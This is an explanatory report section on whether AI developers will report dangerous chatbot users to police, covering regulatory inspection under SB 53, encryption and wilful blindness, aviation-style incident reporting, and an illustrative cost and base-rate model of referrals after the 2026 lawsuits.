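A regulator could supervise frontier developers far more closely than hacked companies. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), and few companies meet both that test and the law's revenue threshold. In the audit model described earlier, a regulator that had to inspect half of Germany's larger firms would need 40,000 audits, while one that had to inspect half of ten frontier developers would need five. Inspectors could read a sample of the conversations reviewers had dismissed and check whether the developer had followed its own threshold.

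No such inspections take place under SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. LawAI wants California to be able to compel records and testimony about incidents involving AI models. The same powers would also work for enforcing a duty to report users, if a legislature created one.

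Even a well-supervised developer sees only part of what people do with AI. It never learns what they type into a model they have downloaded. A service that deletes each conversation at once could still scan for threats, but it would have little to give the police. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that signs of an incident may be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and the apps built on a model, so that no one sees them all.

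De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, expects that some companies might adopt designs that make monitoring difficult. They could move models onto users' devices, or use encryption that lets a computer process data without revealing it. Meta has done something similar with WhatsApp. It reports child abuse material it finds on public Facebook feeds, but WhatsApp's encryption prevents it from finding such material in messages.

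*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) draws a moral line between a system designed to protect users' privacy and one designed to keep the developer ignorant of what it has a duty to know. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. But the same encryption can serve both purposes, so it would be hard to prove why a company had chosen it.

### What aviation can teach

Much of the research on AI incident reporting uses aviation as its model. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines. Pilots and other staff can trust NASA with reports of their mistakes because it doesn't regulate them. NASA removes names from the reports, which the FAA generally can't use for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's various systems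 capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Researchers have no comparable figure for cyber incidents that companies must report by law.

This kind of reporting scheme doesn't always carry over to other industries. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar scheme, which NASA also runs. Wei and Heim think AI companies might be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

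*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation rules as evidence that regulators can require reports without punishing the people who make them. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a similar proposal for AI, which would separate reporting from liability and set up independent investigators. Both ideas suit self-reports but are much less useful for police referrals, because a pilot's account of a near-collision is still valuable without the pilot's name, while the police can do nothing about a threat from an unnamed user.

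Developers could still use an aviation-style scheme to learn from their decisions about users. If a reviewer cleared a user who later bought a gun but was stopped before hurting anyone, the developer could send an anonymous account to a neutral body, which would share it with other developers. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near-misses in AI.

### A developer's costs before and after the lawsuits

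In the earlier example of a developer deciding on a referral, its silence always came to light after an attack. If it might stay secret instead, a developer that cared only about cost would refer a user when:

C < p × q × (F + L)

Here q is the chance that the silence comes to light after an attack, and the other terms mean what they did in that example. All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose a referral costs $25,000, including staff time, lost customers and the risk of a privacy lawsuit, and the user has a 1% chance of attacking. Before the lawsuits of 2026, the developer might have expected a 20% chance of exposure at a cost of $5 million. The average cost of silence was then:

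1% × 20% × $5 million = $10,000

Silence was cheaper than a referral. After the lawsuits, the developer might expect an 80% chance of exposure at a cost of $30 million:

1% × 80% × $30 million = $240,000

The developer now calls the police. It reports this user whenever the chance of exposure multiplied by the cost of exposure is more than $2.5 million. Even if the cost had stayed at $5 million, a rise in the chance from 20% to just over 50% would have been enough.

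The lawsuits lower the threshold for a referral from a 2.5% chance of an attack to about 0.1%. They therefore change the decision for users whose chance of attacking is between those two figures. A user with a 40% chance of attacking was worth reporting even before the lawsuits, because not reporting them would have cost the developer an average of $400,000.

The real costs have probably moved in the same direction. By early September, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer harm and wrongful death suits, including 30 new ones over Tumbler Ridge (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the latest plaintiffs include teachers, students and a principal who were at the school. British Columbia says it has had to pay for a replacement school and mental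 health care, according to Bot Mutiny. A single attack can therefore bring claims from survivors and a government as well as from bereaved families.

But developers don't yet know how much they might have to pay. As of 2025, American courts had largely left open whether developers are liable for what their chatbots say, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' suicides, but those cases were not mainly about a failure to call the police. If judges dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, the expected cost of silence will fall again. Successful privacy suits could also make silence the cheaper choice again, which in the example would happen if a referral cost more than $240,000.

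### One billion users and 1,000 plotters

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when very few users are dangerous. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot has one billion users and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. The developer's software flags 90% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then uphold 80% of the correct flags and 0.1% of the false ones.

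| | Real plotters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by software | 900 | About 1,000,000 |
| Referred by reviewers | 720 | About 1,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 1,000 concerns a real plotter, but about 42% of the cases referred after review do. Those referrals would be well worth investigating, but it would be useless to send the police every flag unreviewed. At five minutes per case, the reviews would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 40 people, which a company with a billion users could easily afford.

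The share of referrals that are right depends heavily on how careful the reviewers are. If they kept 1% of the false cases instead of 0.1%, the developer would refer about 10,000 innocent users to the police along with the same 720 plotters, and only 7% of referrals would be right. The share would also fall to 7% if reviewers were as careful as before but there were only 100 plotters. A developer can't easily tell how careful its reviewers are, because it rarely learns what a user would have done.

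In the original example, the developer does not report 280 plotters to the police, because its software misses 100 and its reviewers dismiss 180. After an attack, only the 180 would expose the developer to a lawsuit like those over Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had read their conversations.

### Silence or too many reports?

Experience with cyber incidents suggests that developers will keep quiet, while bank and child abuse reporting suggests that they will report too much. Either could happen under the cost rule. If every plotter in the example would attack unless the police intervened, each user whom reviewers dismissed would have about a 0.018% chance of attacking. Silence about each of these users would therefore cost about $4,300 on average at the prices after the lawsuits. A referral costs $25,000, so the developer refers only the users whom its reviewers find credible. If a standard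 form and legal protection cut the cost of a referral below $4,300, referring all one million flagged users would be cheaper.

A developer could also avoid most of these problems by not monitoring its users. Fortune (2026) and Lior both warn that a broad duty to warn could lead companies to monitor less. This is the best argument for expecting developers not to report, because a company that doesn't read what its users write has no dissenting reviewers and no record of a decision not to call the police. It is also consistent with the record of the largest online platforms in Germany, which sent very few direct reports under a law that did not require them to search. But a developer that cut its monitoring soon after Tumbler Ridge would have to defend that choice after the next attack. Developers also have other reasons to watch for misuse, such as keeping hackers off their systems.

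The best argument that developers would over-report is that their mistakes do them little harm. A wrongly reported user may lose weeks of freedom, and the police lose time, but the developer may never hear about either. The user may not even know who made the report, since none of the six developers promises to tell them. OpenAI is also the only one of the six to state in its documents that a person decides on referrals, so the others could automate theirs without breaking a published promise. There is no sign of a flood of reports so far. OpenAI's published figure is a little over two referrals a day, well below the example's 1,720 a year, which is nearly five a day.

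Developers seem more likely to over-report threats of violence that their staff have read, because a missed attack can have such serious consequences. They seem more likely to under-report fraud, their own failures and conversations that nobody reads. A law that punished only missed reports to the police could make both problems worse. LawAI has proposed a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents caused by AI models. Extending that duty to cover dangerous users would make it harder for developers to stop looking for them. Requiring a person to read each case before it goes to the police would filter out most false alarms.
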